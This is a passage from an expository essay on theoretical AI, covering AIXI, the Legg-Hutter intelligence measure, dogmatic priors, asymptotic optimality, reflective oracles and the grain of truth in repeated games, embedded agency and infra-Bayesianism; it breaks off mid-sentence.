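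The two-lever machine from the previous section shows how the measure works. Suppose its two programs, with weights 1/4 and 1/8, are the only environments, and all rewards are divided by ten so that ten pulls bring at most 1. An agent that always pulls the left lever receives 0.5 under either program and scores 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875. AIXI tries the right lever first, receives 0.45 under the first program and 1 under the second, and scores 1/4 × 0.45 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.2375.

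No policy can score higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The sum in the measure is the expected reward under the mixture ξ, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this expectation. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence of its intelligence, and any such evidence would have to show that the measure itself is a good one.

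Legg and Hutter argue that their measure of intelligence ranks simple agents in a plausible order. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so gets little weight, and Deep Blue does badly almost everywhere else. It scores lower than an agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. That agent scores lower than one that also plans two steps ahead and can discover, for example, that climbing a playground slide is worth the effort because of the ride down. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. The scores are incomputable, so Legg and Veness (2011) could only estimate them in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

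### Heaven and hell

AIXI does well on average, but no agent can do as well as AIμ, the informed agent, in every environment. Consider two worlds in which only the first action matters. In one, pulling the left lever brings a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, and pulling the right brings 0 forever. In the other, the levers have the opposite effects. Leike and Hutter (2015) call the two outcomes heaven and hell in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

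A short program can describe each world, so both have considerable weight in AIXI's mixture. AIμ chooses correctly in each. An agent that does not know which world it is in has no percepts to guide its first pull. Whichever lever it chooses, it loses all the possible reward in one of the worlds. If it tosses a coin, it gets half the possible reward on average in both.

This limit applies to every agent that has to learn, so it doesn't count against AIXI in particular, but it does restrict what anyone can prove about AIXI. In 2002 Hutter showed that if some agent can eventually earn as much on average as the informed agent in every environment in a class, then so can the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of those environments. The result doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent can match the informed agent's average reward in the long run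 in both heaven-and-hell worlds.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This can be a substantial achievement in a small class of environments. Suppose the class contains only the two programs of the lever example, and the agent gets ten pulls. An agent that always pulls the right-hand lever receives either 0 or 10, depending on the program. An agent that tries the right-hand lever once and then adapts receives either 4.5 or 10, so always pulling the right-hand lever is not Pareto optimal.

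The stubborn policy becomes Pareto optimal when the class includes every computable environment. One of those environments gives no reward for the first pull of the right lever. If the second pull is also on the right, it gives a reward of 1 for that pull and every later one. If the second pull is on the left, it never gives a reward. The stubborn agent receives 9 in this environment, and the adaptable agent receives nothing.

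Leike and Hutter use this idea to prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than some policy in some environment, there is a first history after which the two choose different actions. We can then construct another environment that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 for ever if the next action is the one the policy would take, and 0 for ever otherwise. The policy does better than the rival there, so the rival is not at least as good in every environment. The new environment is always computable, even if the policy isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

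Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments", since each rewards one policy and punishes the others. Every policy has them, even one that does nothing, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from any other agent. Any ranking of agents has to come from the weights on the environments, which the reference machine determines.

### A prior that makes every action equal

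Leike and Hutter found two kinds of reference machine on which AIXI fails badly, although the bounds on Solomonoff's method had suggested that the choice of machine does little harm.

The first applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose it has two levers. The new machine treats the first m bits of every program as a switching code, with one bit for each cycle. If the bit is 1, the machine swaps the levers in that cycle before passing the agent's choice to the rest of the program, which then runs as it would on an ordinary machine. All the codes have the same length and hence the same weight. Whichever lever the agent pulls, the rest of the program receives "left" under half the codes and "right" under the other half. The agent can't learn how the levers will be connected, because the bit for one cycle contains no information about the next.

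Under this indifference prior, all policies have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is still universal, because it can run every program of the ordinary machine once m bits are added to each. Leike and Hutter regard it as unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and somebody must design it for a particular lifetime. If the agent lived longer on the same machine, its later actions would begin to matter.

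### A prior that makes AIXI dogmatic

The second kind of machine is more troubling because it also works for long lives. We can add a third program to the lever example, for a deadly world where the left lever still gives a reward of 0.5 but the first pull of the right lever ends all reward forever. The reference machine could make this program so short that it has a probability of 0.9, leaving the two original programs to share the remaining 0.1 in the same proportion as before.

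The left lever is still worth m/2, since it pays 0.5 in all three worlds. The value of trying the right lever first falls to a tenth of what it was:

$$0.1\times\left(\frac{2m}{3}-\frac13\right)$$

| Pulls (m) | Left lever only | Right lever first, two original programs | Right lever first, deadly world added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 66.33 | 6.63 |

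AIXI now pulls the left lever however long it lives. Each pull gives a reward of 0.5, as all three programs predict, so the probability of the deadly world stays at 0.9. On the machine at the end of the previous section, by contrast, more than 1,024 pulls were enough to make the right lever worth trying. At a probability of 0.9, a long-lived agent would risk the right lever here only if the left one gave less than about 0.036 per pull, because it would then have little to lose. Even a probability of 1/4 for the deadly world would keep AIXI on the left lever forever.

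Leike and Hutter prove this in general. For any computable policy π, they construct a world that behaves just like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell the first time it departs from π. Because π is computable, the new world is computable too, and giving it a large weight still leaves every other environment with some weight, so the resulting prior is still universal. As long as the agent follows π, the new world and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. AIXI with this dogmatic prior therefore follows π for as long as ξ gives π an expected reward above a small threshold, which the designer of the prior can set as low as desired. For a finite lifetime, this works for any policy, computable or not.

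The policy π can be very poor. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. Its average reward of 1/3 is above the threshold, so AIXI keeps following π and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead would not get stuck this way, because it ignores the threat to later rewards.

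This prior does not contradict on-policy convergence, which guarantees only that AIXI learns what the left lever is worth.

### What the score depends on

The Legg–Hutter measure uses the same weights as AIXI, so it has the same weakness. If one scores agents on an ordinary machine but builds AIXI on a dogmatic one, AIXI can be made to follow almost the worst possible policy and score near the bottom of the scale. Changing the machine used for scoring can also give an unchanged AIXI a low score. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment in which that action leads to the lowest possible reward forever and every other first action leads to the highest. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. On another machine, an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score.

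Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the reference machine. Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding contrived machines, which would be an obvious response. Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the procedure yields no stable set of weights. Another proposal, to accept only machines that need short interpreters for each other's programs, does not exclude dogmatic machines. If the threshold is 0.1, the dogmatic machine can run any program of the ordinary machine with only four extra bits, and the ordinary machine needs only a short interpreter for the dogmatic machine's programs as long as π is a simple policy. The proposal also needs a starting machine, and choosing one raises the original question again.

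### Can AIXI catch up in the long run?

A criterion that does not depend on the prior would avoid these difficulties. The main candidate is asymptotic optimality, which has several versions. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero, however poorly the agent performs at first.

| Version | What must happen to the gap | Agents that meet it in all computable environments |
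|---|---|---|
| Strong | It tends to zero with probability 1 | No deterministic agent |
| In mean | Its expected size tends to zero | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | Its average over all cycles so far tends to zero | BayesExp, if its horizon grows slowly enough |

Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can meet the strong version. An environment can change at any time, so that a previously worthless action starts to yield reward. To detect such changes, the agent must keep exploring forever, sometimes for as long as its whole horizon. Whenever it explores and nothing has changed, it loses reward and again does worse than an optimal agent would.

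AIXI fails all three versions. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010 with what he calls the good-enough effect. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle, and another starts an excursion without reward that lasts for almost the whole horizon. If AIXI went on such excursions for ever, it would learn to predict correctly that they bring almost no reward. But the true environment keeps at least its original weight in AIXI's mixture, and this weight alone guarantees a higher expected return from the first action. AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some point. Now take an environment that is identical up to that point, but in which the second action gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it keeps choosing the first action and its reward stays 1/2 below the optimum for ever.

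An agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture does become optimal in one important class of environments, provided its horizon keeps growing. In these environments, the current percept contains everything relevant to the future and the agent can always return to any earlier situation, so no mistake is permanent. This class excludes the deadly lever and many real dangers.

Other agents become optimal in more environments because they explore more. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in his 2013 doctoral thesis, follows AIXI's policy most of the time. But whenever the information it could gain within its horizon exceeds a threshold, it stops pursuing reward and follows the most informative policy for one horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never stops exploring altogether. This only works if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. With a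 horizon proportional to age, which Hutter once considered for AIXI, no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal, because exploration takes up too large a share of its life.

In Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for the length of a horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the original two lever programs, it has a 1/3 chance of drawing the one in which the right lever pays more, so the chance that it has still not tried the right lever after ten draws is below 2 per cent.

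Both agents would also escape the dogmatic prior, but only by taking a large risk. In the three-program example, Thompson sampling draws the program with the generous right lever with probability 1/30, so it has an almost 97 per cent chance of pulling that lever within 100 draws. BayesExp pulls it as soon as its threshold falls below the information it expects to gain, about 0.56 bits. Yet both agents assign a 90 per cent probability to this pull ending all reward. Leike and Hutter criticise BayesExp on the same grounds, because it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

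Asymptotic optimality does not measure the damage done by pulling the deadly lever, because it compares the agent only with the best that any agent could do from its present position. After the pull, the best possible reward is zero, so an agent stuck in this "hell" counts as optimal. One way to meet the standard is therefore to fall into a trap as early as possible. Anyone who wanted a safe or useful agent would prefer AIXI's caution here, as long as there was some reason to believe the lever was deadly. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good optimality criterion for general agents would be.

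### Optimal relative to a prior

A defender of AIXI can reply that it makes the best use of what it has reason to believe, and that exploring more would lower its expected reward. On this view, AIXI was never supposed to find the best policy in every environment.

This is the accepted standard in simpler problems. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly between arms with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 either 80 per cent or 30 per cent of the time, with equal probability. If the agent tries the uncertain arm three times and gets nothing, the probability that it is the good arm drops to about 0.02. With twenty pulls left, another try would bring an average gain of at most 0.14 and an expected loss of about 0.20, so the agent should give up on the arm. A good arm fails three times in a row in one case out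 of 125, and the agent will then never find out what it has missed. But nobody would call its decision unintelligent, just as nobody would say that of the player who says yes to the thirteenth banknote. In 1979, John Gittins found an efficient way to calculate the best strategy for a large class of such problems, and that strategy also sometimes settles on the wrong arm.

Genewein and colleagues write that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment.

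The reply answers the charge that AIXI reasons badly, since an agent with good grounds for giving the deadly world a probability of 0.9 should leave the right lever alone. It is a weaker defence of the original claim that AIXI is the most intelligent *unbiased* agent. The agent in the bandit problem gave up because an arm had failed three times, whereas the dogmatic agent has never seen a lever end all reward. Its 0.9 comes from the programming language used to write down the hypotheses. Every computable policy that earns more than a minimal reward is the optimal one for some such language, so optimality relative to a prior means little unless there is a reason to prefer some priors to others.

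### No free lunch

If all possibilities are treated equally to avoid the choice, no agent does better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible optimisation problems, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In a simple example from prediction, one predictor guesses that the third bit of a three-bit string will repeat the second, and another guesses that it will differ. If all eight possible strings count equally, each predictor is right for four of them, and so is any other predictor.

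Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether the theorems rule out any formal account of general intelligence. They answer that intelligence can be useful only in worlds with some regularity, because a completely random world offers nothing to learn. An algorithm can outperform others across the regular worlds if it does worse in the rest. They stress that regularity is an assumption about the world, not a necessary truth. They see a dilemma in how much to assume, because stronger assumptions make an algorithm more efficient wherever they hold but are more likely to be false.

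The weights 2⁻ᴷ are an assumption of this kind. The no-free-lunch theorems require equal weights, so they do not apply to the Legg–Hutter measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disputes the assumption. It welcomes relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

Accepting Occam's razor does not settle what counts as simple. The dogmatic prior also gives more weight to shorter programs, but on its reference machine, one of the shortest programs describes the world that punishes every departure from the policy π. The case for assuming some regularity is strong, since every learner must do so. But it supports all universal priors equally, including those that make AIXI perform badly. The intelligence tests that Legg and Hutter cite show only that people share a rough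 sense of simplicity, and they don't identify which reference machine would express it.

### How researchers use the measure now

In their 2026 report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, Hutter and Orseau, use the Legg–Hutter measure to describe a continuum of intelligence. Human-level artificial general intelligence, which they define as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, is one point on this continuum. Superintelligence is further up, and means a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the upper end of the continuum, which real systems can approach from below.

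They use the score to make precise what happens as systems are judged on broader and broader classes of tasks. They call this use "not literal", and they calculate no scores and set no threshold at which superintelligence begins. They note that a specialised system, such as a large neural network, may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set grows towards all computable tasks, AIXI is certain to overtake the specialised system eventually, provided that AIXI has received the same training data.

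Their two working definitions survive the objection from the reference machine because they compare systems with people and do not depend on the measure. The continuum is more vulnerable to the objection, because every reference machine produces its own ordering of agents with its own AIXI at the top, and on some machines an agent that does nothing ranks just below AIXI. The claim that AIXI will overtake specialised systems likewise holds only if the broader set of tasks has the same weights as AIXI's prior. Training data would not necessarily help, because the dogmatic world matches ξ in every observation for as long as the agent obeys. It would therefore predict a library of recorded experience as well as ξ does and lose no weight relative to ξ.

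Genewein and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that researchers often regard the choice of universal machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that in practice it may be more than a theoretical nuisance. They also mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in ours. Restricting the measure to tasks of human interest would answer this criticism, though a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then serve as the prior, determining which regularities the predictor expects. Such a predictor might suit our world far better than one based on an arbitrary machine, but its expectations would come from what people had chosen to record,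 so it could no longer be called unbiased.

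## Does AIXI still assume knowledge that no real agent could have?

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, but it starts with a list of every computable environment, and Hutter's guarantees hold only if the true one is on that list. This assumption is called realisability. One can therefore object that, although Hutter removed knowledge of the true environment from the theory when he replaced μ with ξ, AIXI still assumes complete knowledge of the possibilities. It still has much to learn, because it must work out which environment on the list is the true one. If the true one is not on the list, no amount of experience will let AIXI identify it.

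### What happens when the truth is not on the list

Formally, realisability means that the prior gives the true environment a weight above zero. The limit on the mistakes Solomonoff's method makes depended on this, because the total weight could not fall below the weight of the true program. Without a true program, the total has no such minimum, and the mistakes can go on for ever.

Suppose an agent watches somebody toss a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 1/4 and that it has a probability of 3/4. It gives them equal weight at first. Every head then multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and every tail divides them by three, so that

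$$\frac{P(3/4\mid\text{tosses})}{P(1/4\mid\text{tosses})}=3^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the excess is 100 and the odds that the coin favours heads are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to one. The agent is practically certain of this bias, even though about one in three series of 10,000 fair tosses is at least this uneven in one direction or the other. If the tossing never stops, the excess will reverse again and again, and the agent will keep switching between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails, although the coin is fair.

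Acting on these beliefs loses money. If a ticket that pays 1 for heads is on sale at 0.70, the agent buys it whenever heads lead tails by at least three. It expects to gain up to 0.05 on each ticket but loses 0.20 on average. More data will not correct this, because Bayes's rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another and does not test whether any of them is good. If the list had also included the fair coin, with a prior weight of only one in a billion, the same 10,000 tosses would have favoured it by more than 10⁵⁹⁰ to one.

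A list without the truth is not always this harmful, because the harm depends on how close the nearest hypothesis is to the truth. With hypotheses of 1/4 and 0.6, the agent would settle on 0.6, the less mistaken of the two, and stay there. For the earlier coin with an incomputable bias, the error vanished. An agent faces the further danger that the hypothesis that best predicts most percepts is wrong about the few that determine its reward.

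AIXI's own list includes any physics that a computer can simulate. On that basis, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* claims that AIXI would be able to learn any learnable task. But the list leaves out AIXI itself, which is an important omission.

### Why AIXI is not on its own list

AIXI cannot be a program. Suppose it were, and consider again the task of guessing the next bit of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and an agent that looks one cycle ahead. A second program could compute AIXI's first guess and print the opposite bit, then compute what AIXI would guess after that failure and print the opposite again, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, so by Hutter's bound AIXI would make only a finite number of mistakes on it. But AIXI would guess every bit wrong, which contradicts the bound.

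An environment that contains a second AIXI has to produce that AIXI's actions. In general no program can do this, so such an environment is not on the list either. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the convergence theorem does not apply when one AIXI meets another. Neither is then guaranteed to learn to predict the other, although a guarantee would be most welcome when an intelligent agent deals with its equals. They might still predict each other well, for example if the second AIXI happened to fall into a simple routine, which the first could learn as easily as any other regularity.

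An agent that plans its best response to everything on a list tends to be more complex than anything on the list. Economists ran into this difficulty before AIXI existed.

### The grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game infinitely many times and learn about one another by Bayes's rule. They showed that if every player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. They called this condition a grain of truth, and it is realisability for an environment that contains other agents.

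*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that the players consider only policies that cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. There is one such policy for each t, and one that never defects first. Whatever weights a player puts on these policies, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon and to defect from then on, which is itself one of the policies. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting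 for ever.

The list could also include tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may then do well to offer cooperation again, in case the other is playing tit-for-tat and will return the offer. No policy on the list makes such an offer, so the list no longer contains the best response.

Adding the missing policy to the first player's list may not solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues describe, the opponent's beliefs then change, his best response changes with them, and the new response may also be missing from the list. Adding that one can cause the same problem again. A list of all possible policies would leave nothing out, but it is uncountably infinite, so no prior can give every policy on it a positive weight. A list with one equilibrium policy for each player contains the truth but leaves the players nothing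 to learn. The theory needs a large list that already contains the best responses to itself. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no such list existed, and for more than twenty years the known examples were toys like the first list above.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

A player can try to predict an opponent by running the opponent's program. If the opponent does the same, the two programs keep running each other and neither returns an answer. Leike and colleagues avoid this loop with a reflective oracle, a device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had described in 2015.

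A program can query the oracle while it runs. Each query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle must return yes if that program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. The oracle is called reflective because the program in the query can itself query the same oracle.

This seems to invite a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, since a constant yes makes the program always output 0 and a constant no makes it always output 1. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. The only consistent answer here is to say yes half the time, which makes the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly 1/2.

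The new list consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Two facts make it work. The first is that the weighted mixture of everything on the list is on the list too, because a program with the oracle can also calculate the mixture. The second is that such a program can choose the best action. Suppose the choice is between a and b, whose values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks the oracle whether the following probability is above 1/2:

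$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent does a. If b is better, the oracle answers no and the agent does b. An ordinary program that calculated the two values ever more precisely would run forever if they were equal, because it could never rule out a tiny difference. When the values are equal, the oracle answers at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

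An agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture is therefore itself a program with access to the oracle, so agents of this kind can have one another on their lists. Unlike the original AIXI, this version can represent a world that contains its equals.

Leike and colleagues also prove that an ordinary program can approach one such oracle in the limit. The program makes a table of answers to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps with the table in place of the oracle, and checks for contradictions. It then tries to extend the table to another question, with finer probabilities. If every extension fails, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so every part of the answer eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when that has happened.

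### What agents with the oracle learn

The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would now apply immediately. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper neither correctly stated nor proved this part. They prove that in any computable game that the players know and repeat for ever, play comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium if each player's beliefs about the others cover all policies that programs with the oracle can carry out. They also drop the earlier paper's condition that the players must know one another to be Bayesian.

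The result is surprising for games such as matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Yet someone who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise, because some definite choice is always at least as good. The list includes the policy that takes the oracle's random answer at a tie, but policies that always make a definite choice may be missing because they are too hard to compute, even with the oracle.

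When the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to bring them to an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Each could win every round by adapting to the other's routine, but both have dogmatic priors of the kind described in the previous section and expect disaster if they try anything else. They never reach an equilibrium, even though each has the other on its list of possibilities. If all players use Thompson sampling instead, their policies do approach best responses in every computable game, known or unknown, but Thompson sampling is reckless in the way the deadly lever example showed.

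The repair solves the realisability problem, but it moves part of the assumed knowledge into the oracle that all players share. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally to the extent that it is natural to give the players the same oracle. Many different reflective oracles exist, so players who share one already agree on how to resolve questions that reasoning alone leaves open.

The repair also changes the kind of problem being solved. Each player still picks the policy with the highest value, but that value depends on the other players' policies, which in turn depend on that player's own. No single quantity ranks the combinations of policies. In matching pennies, for example, whatever one player gains the other loses. The oracle makes the players' choices consistent with one another rather than finding a combination that scores highest overall.

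### An agent inside its own world

Even an agent with the oracle is separate from its environment and acts on it through a channel. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. A real agent is made of the same matter as its surroundings, which can damage or rebuild it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this condition embedded agency.

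The standard example is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. AIXI could come to expect no reward after the anvil falls by watching anvils fall on other machines, because its list includes a program that predicts this, just as it included one for the deadly lever. But it could never learn this by dropping an anvil on itself, and nothing in its formula connects the object under the anvil with the calculation that decides whether to drop it.

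The gap is clearer when damage leaves the agent running. On the two-button machine from the first section, AIμ expects a reward of 2 from three presses, while an agent that presses at random expects about 1.06. Suppose the agent can first collect an extra 0.1 by walking past a strong magnet, which will scramble its processor so that it presses at random afterwards. AIμ's formula gives this detour a value of 2.1, because it maximises over later actions as if the agent will still choose well. The true value is about 1.16. AIμ makes this mistake because complete knowledge of the environment, in the strict sense, does not include knowledge of the agent. The environment μ describes how the machine responds to each press, but not what causes the agent to press.

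The channel is also fixed. AIXI can treat a broken camera as a world that has begun to send blank images. But it cannot acquire new kinds of action, so it could not move a second arm if somebody fitted one.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter examine this version, called joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both, and then plans with the resulting probabilities. Other researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

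Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint method can fail in a very simple world, where every percept is a copy of the action before it. A person would notice the pattern almost at once, and so would ordinary AIXI. But on some sequences of actions, the joint method never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match, because its hypotheses must also account for the actions, which in these sequences follow no computable rule.

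The failure depends on a technical detail. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled at every step to add up to 1, the method learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Nobody yet knows whether something similar holds for environments with chance in them. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that the failure requires an adversary to choose the harmful actions. Joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so whether it would behave well is still unknown, and their result does not establish the common belief that such an agent must fail.

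Meulemans and colleagues, again including Hutter, go further in the same direction. Their agent has beliefs about universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and so contains the agent. The agent revises its beliefs after each action as well as each percept, so it can learn something about the rest of the world from its own behaviour.

The prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above shows what this changes. Suppose an agent plays a single round against what may be a copy of itself. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to universes where both players cooperate, 0.45 to those where both defect, and 0.05 to each mixed outcome. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player also cooperates rises to 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.

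| Beliefs about the other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the agent's own action | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Independent of it, 0.5 for cooperation | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 |

The embedded agent cooperates, while the ordinary one defects. The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it permits this cooperation and because it resembles how current AI models predict. Philosophers still dispute whether the rule is rational, and convergence theorems do not resolve that dispute.

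Meulemans and colleagues argue that the link between the two players is more than an optional belief, and they prove that under the universal prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. If one player's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing a universe with two copies of that player takes only a few bits more, while describing a universe with a particular unrelated second player of the same size may take 2,000. The prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with two copies than to any one universe with such an unrelated player.

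Their main convergence result is that the agent's predictions of percepts and of its own actions both converge to the true probabilities under two conditions. The first is the familiar one that the agent's mixture contains a grain of truth about the actual universe. The second, which they call a grain of uncertainty, is that the mixture gives every possible history a positive probability, because the agent could not otherwise work out what would follow an action it was sure never to take. Including a single completely random universe in the mixture is enough to meet the second condition. The first is harder to meet than before, because the actual universe now includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Changing the prior therefore also changes the universe that the prior has to cover. They meet the first condition with reflective oracles, and also with a new construction, the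 reflective universal inductor, whose existence they prove.

This agent is also a maximiser, because its best response is by definition the policy with the highest value under its beliefs. In searching for that policy, it sets aside its predictions of its own actions and considers every policy it might follow, so on the button machine it would still walk past the magnet. A simpler version in the same paper does better here because it maximises only over its next action and relies on its self-predictions for everything later. If it had learned that magnets scramble machines like itself, it would value the detour at about 1.16 and stay away. Planning less far ahead can therefore help an agent that can lose the ability to carry out its plans.

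Neither version has limited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter see the same problem in AIXI with a reflective oracle, an approach they otherwise consider excellent and perhaps underrated. They call it a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

### A world bigger than the agent

A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it. For example, an agent might occupy 20 cells in a world of 100, where each cell is black or white. The world then has about 10³⁰ possible states and the agent about a million, so each state of the agent must represent about 10²⁴ states of the world on average. The agent can't keep an exact record of even one world of this size, let alone a list of all of them, so in this respect AIXI's list is knowledge that no real agent could have.

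The big world hypothesis is Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's name for the idea that the world always exceeds the agent. Researchers usually model it by artificially limiting the agent's memory or computing time. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent's position inside the world. Its world is a computer of unlimited size, made of cells that all follow the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. One example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, each of which changes according to its eight neighbours. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation.

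An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells for input, output and internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if outside events can reach the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent and its surroundings behave like the agent and environment of reinforcement learning. The division that Hutter assumes for AIXI then follows from how one part of the world is arranged. The anvil also needs no special treatment, because a pattern that drifts into the agent and wrecks it is one more input that changes the internal cells. Nor does anyone have to decide how large the agent may be, since the world is larger than any finite agent.

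They propose that the agent maximise "interactivity" instead of reward. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In their experiments, they measure this by how much lower the agent's prediction errors are than those of a copy that has stopped learning. They prove that the agent's size limits its score, and they argue that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. Standard nonlinear deep networks had trouble keeping their scores up, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew.

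The claim that learning must never stop is not fully general, because the score directly rewards continued learning. A thermostat in a steady climate does its job without learning anything, but it would score badly on this measure. The description of the agent's position is stronger, and one can accept it without accepting interactivity as the goal. But that description doesn't specify which false or incomplete hypotheses a small agent should keep.

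### Hypotheses about part of the world

A finite agent may be unable to hold a hypothesis that is both true and complete, but it can hold a true hypothesis about part of its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory called infra-Bayesianism on this idea, and began publishing it in 2020. Each of AIXI's hypotheses gives a definite probability to every percept. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, and it is true if any one of them is. For example, the set for "every second bit is 0" contains every way of filling in the other bits, including ways that no program could produce. An agent can therefore rely on the pattern without assuming anything about the other bits.

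An ordinary Bayesian would have to spread weights over the members of the set. The infra-Bayesian agent asks instead what a policy would earn under the worst of them. If the hypotheses are sets H₁, H₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it begins with the policy

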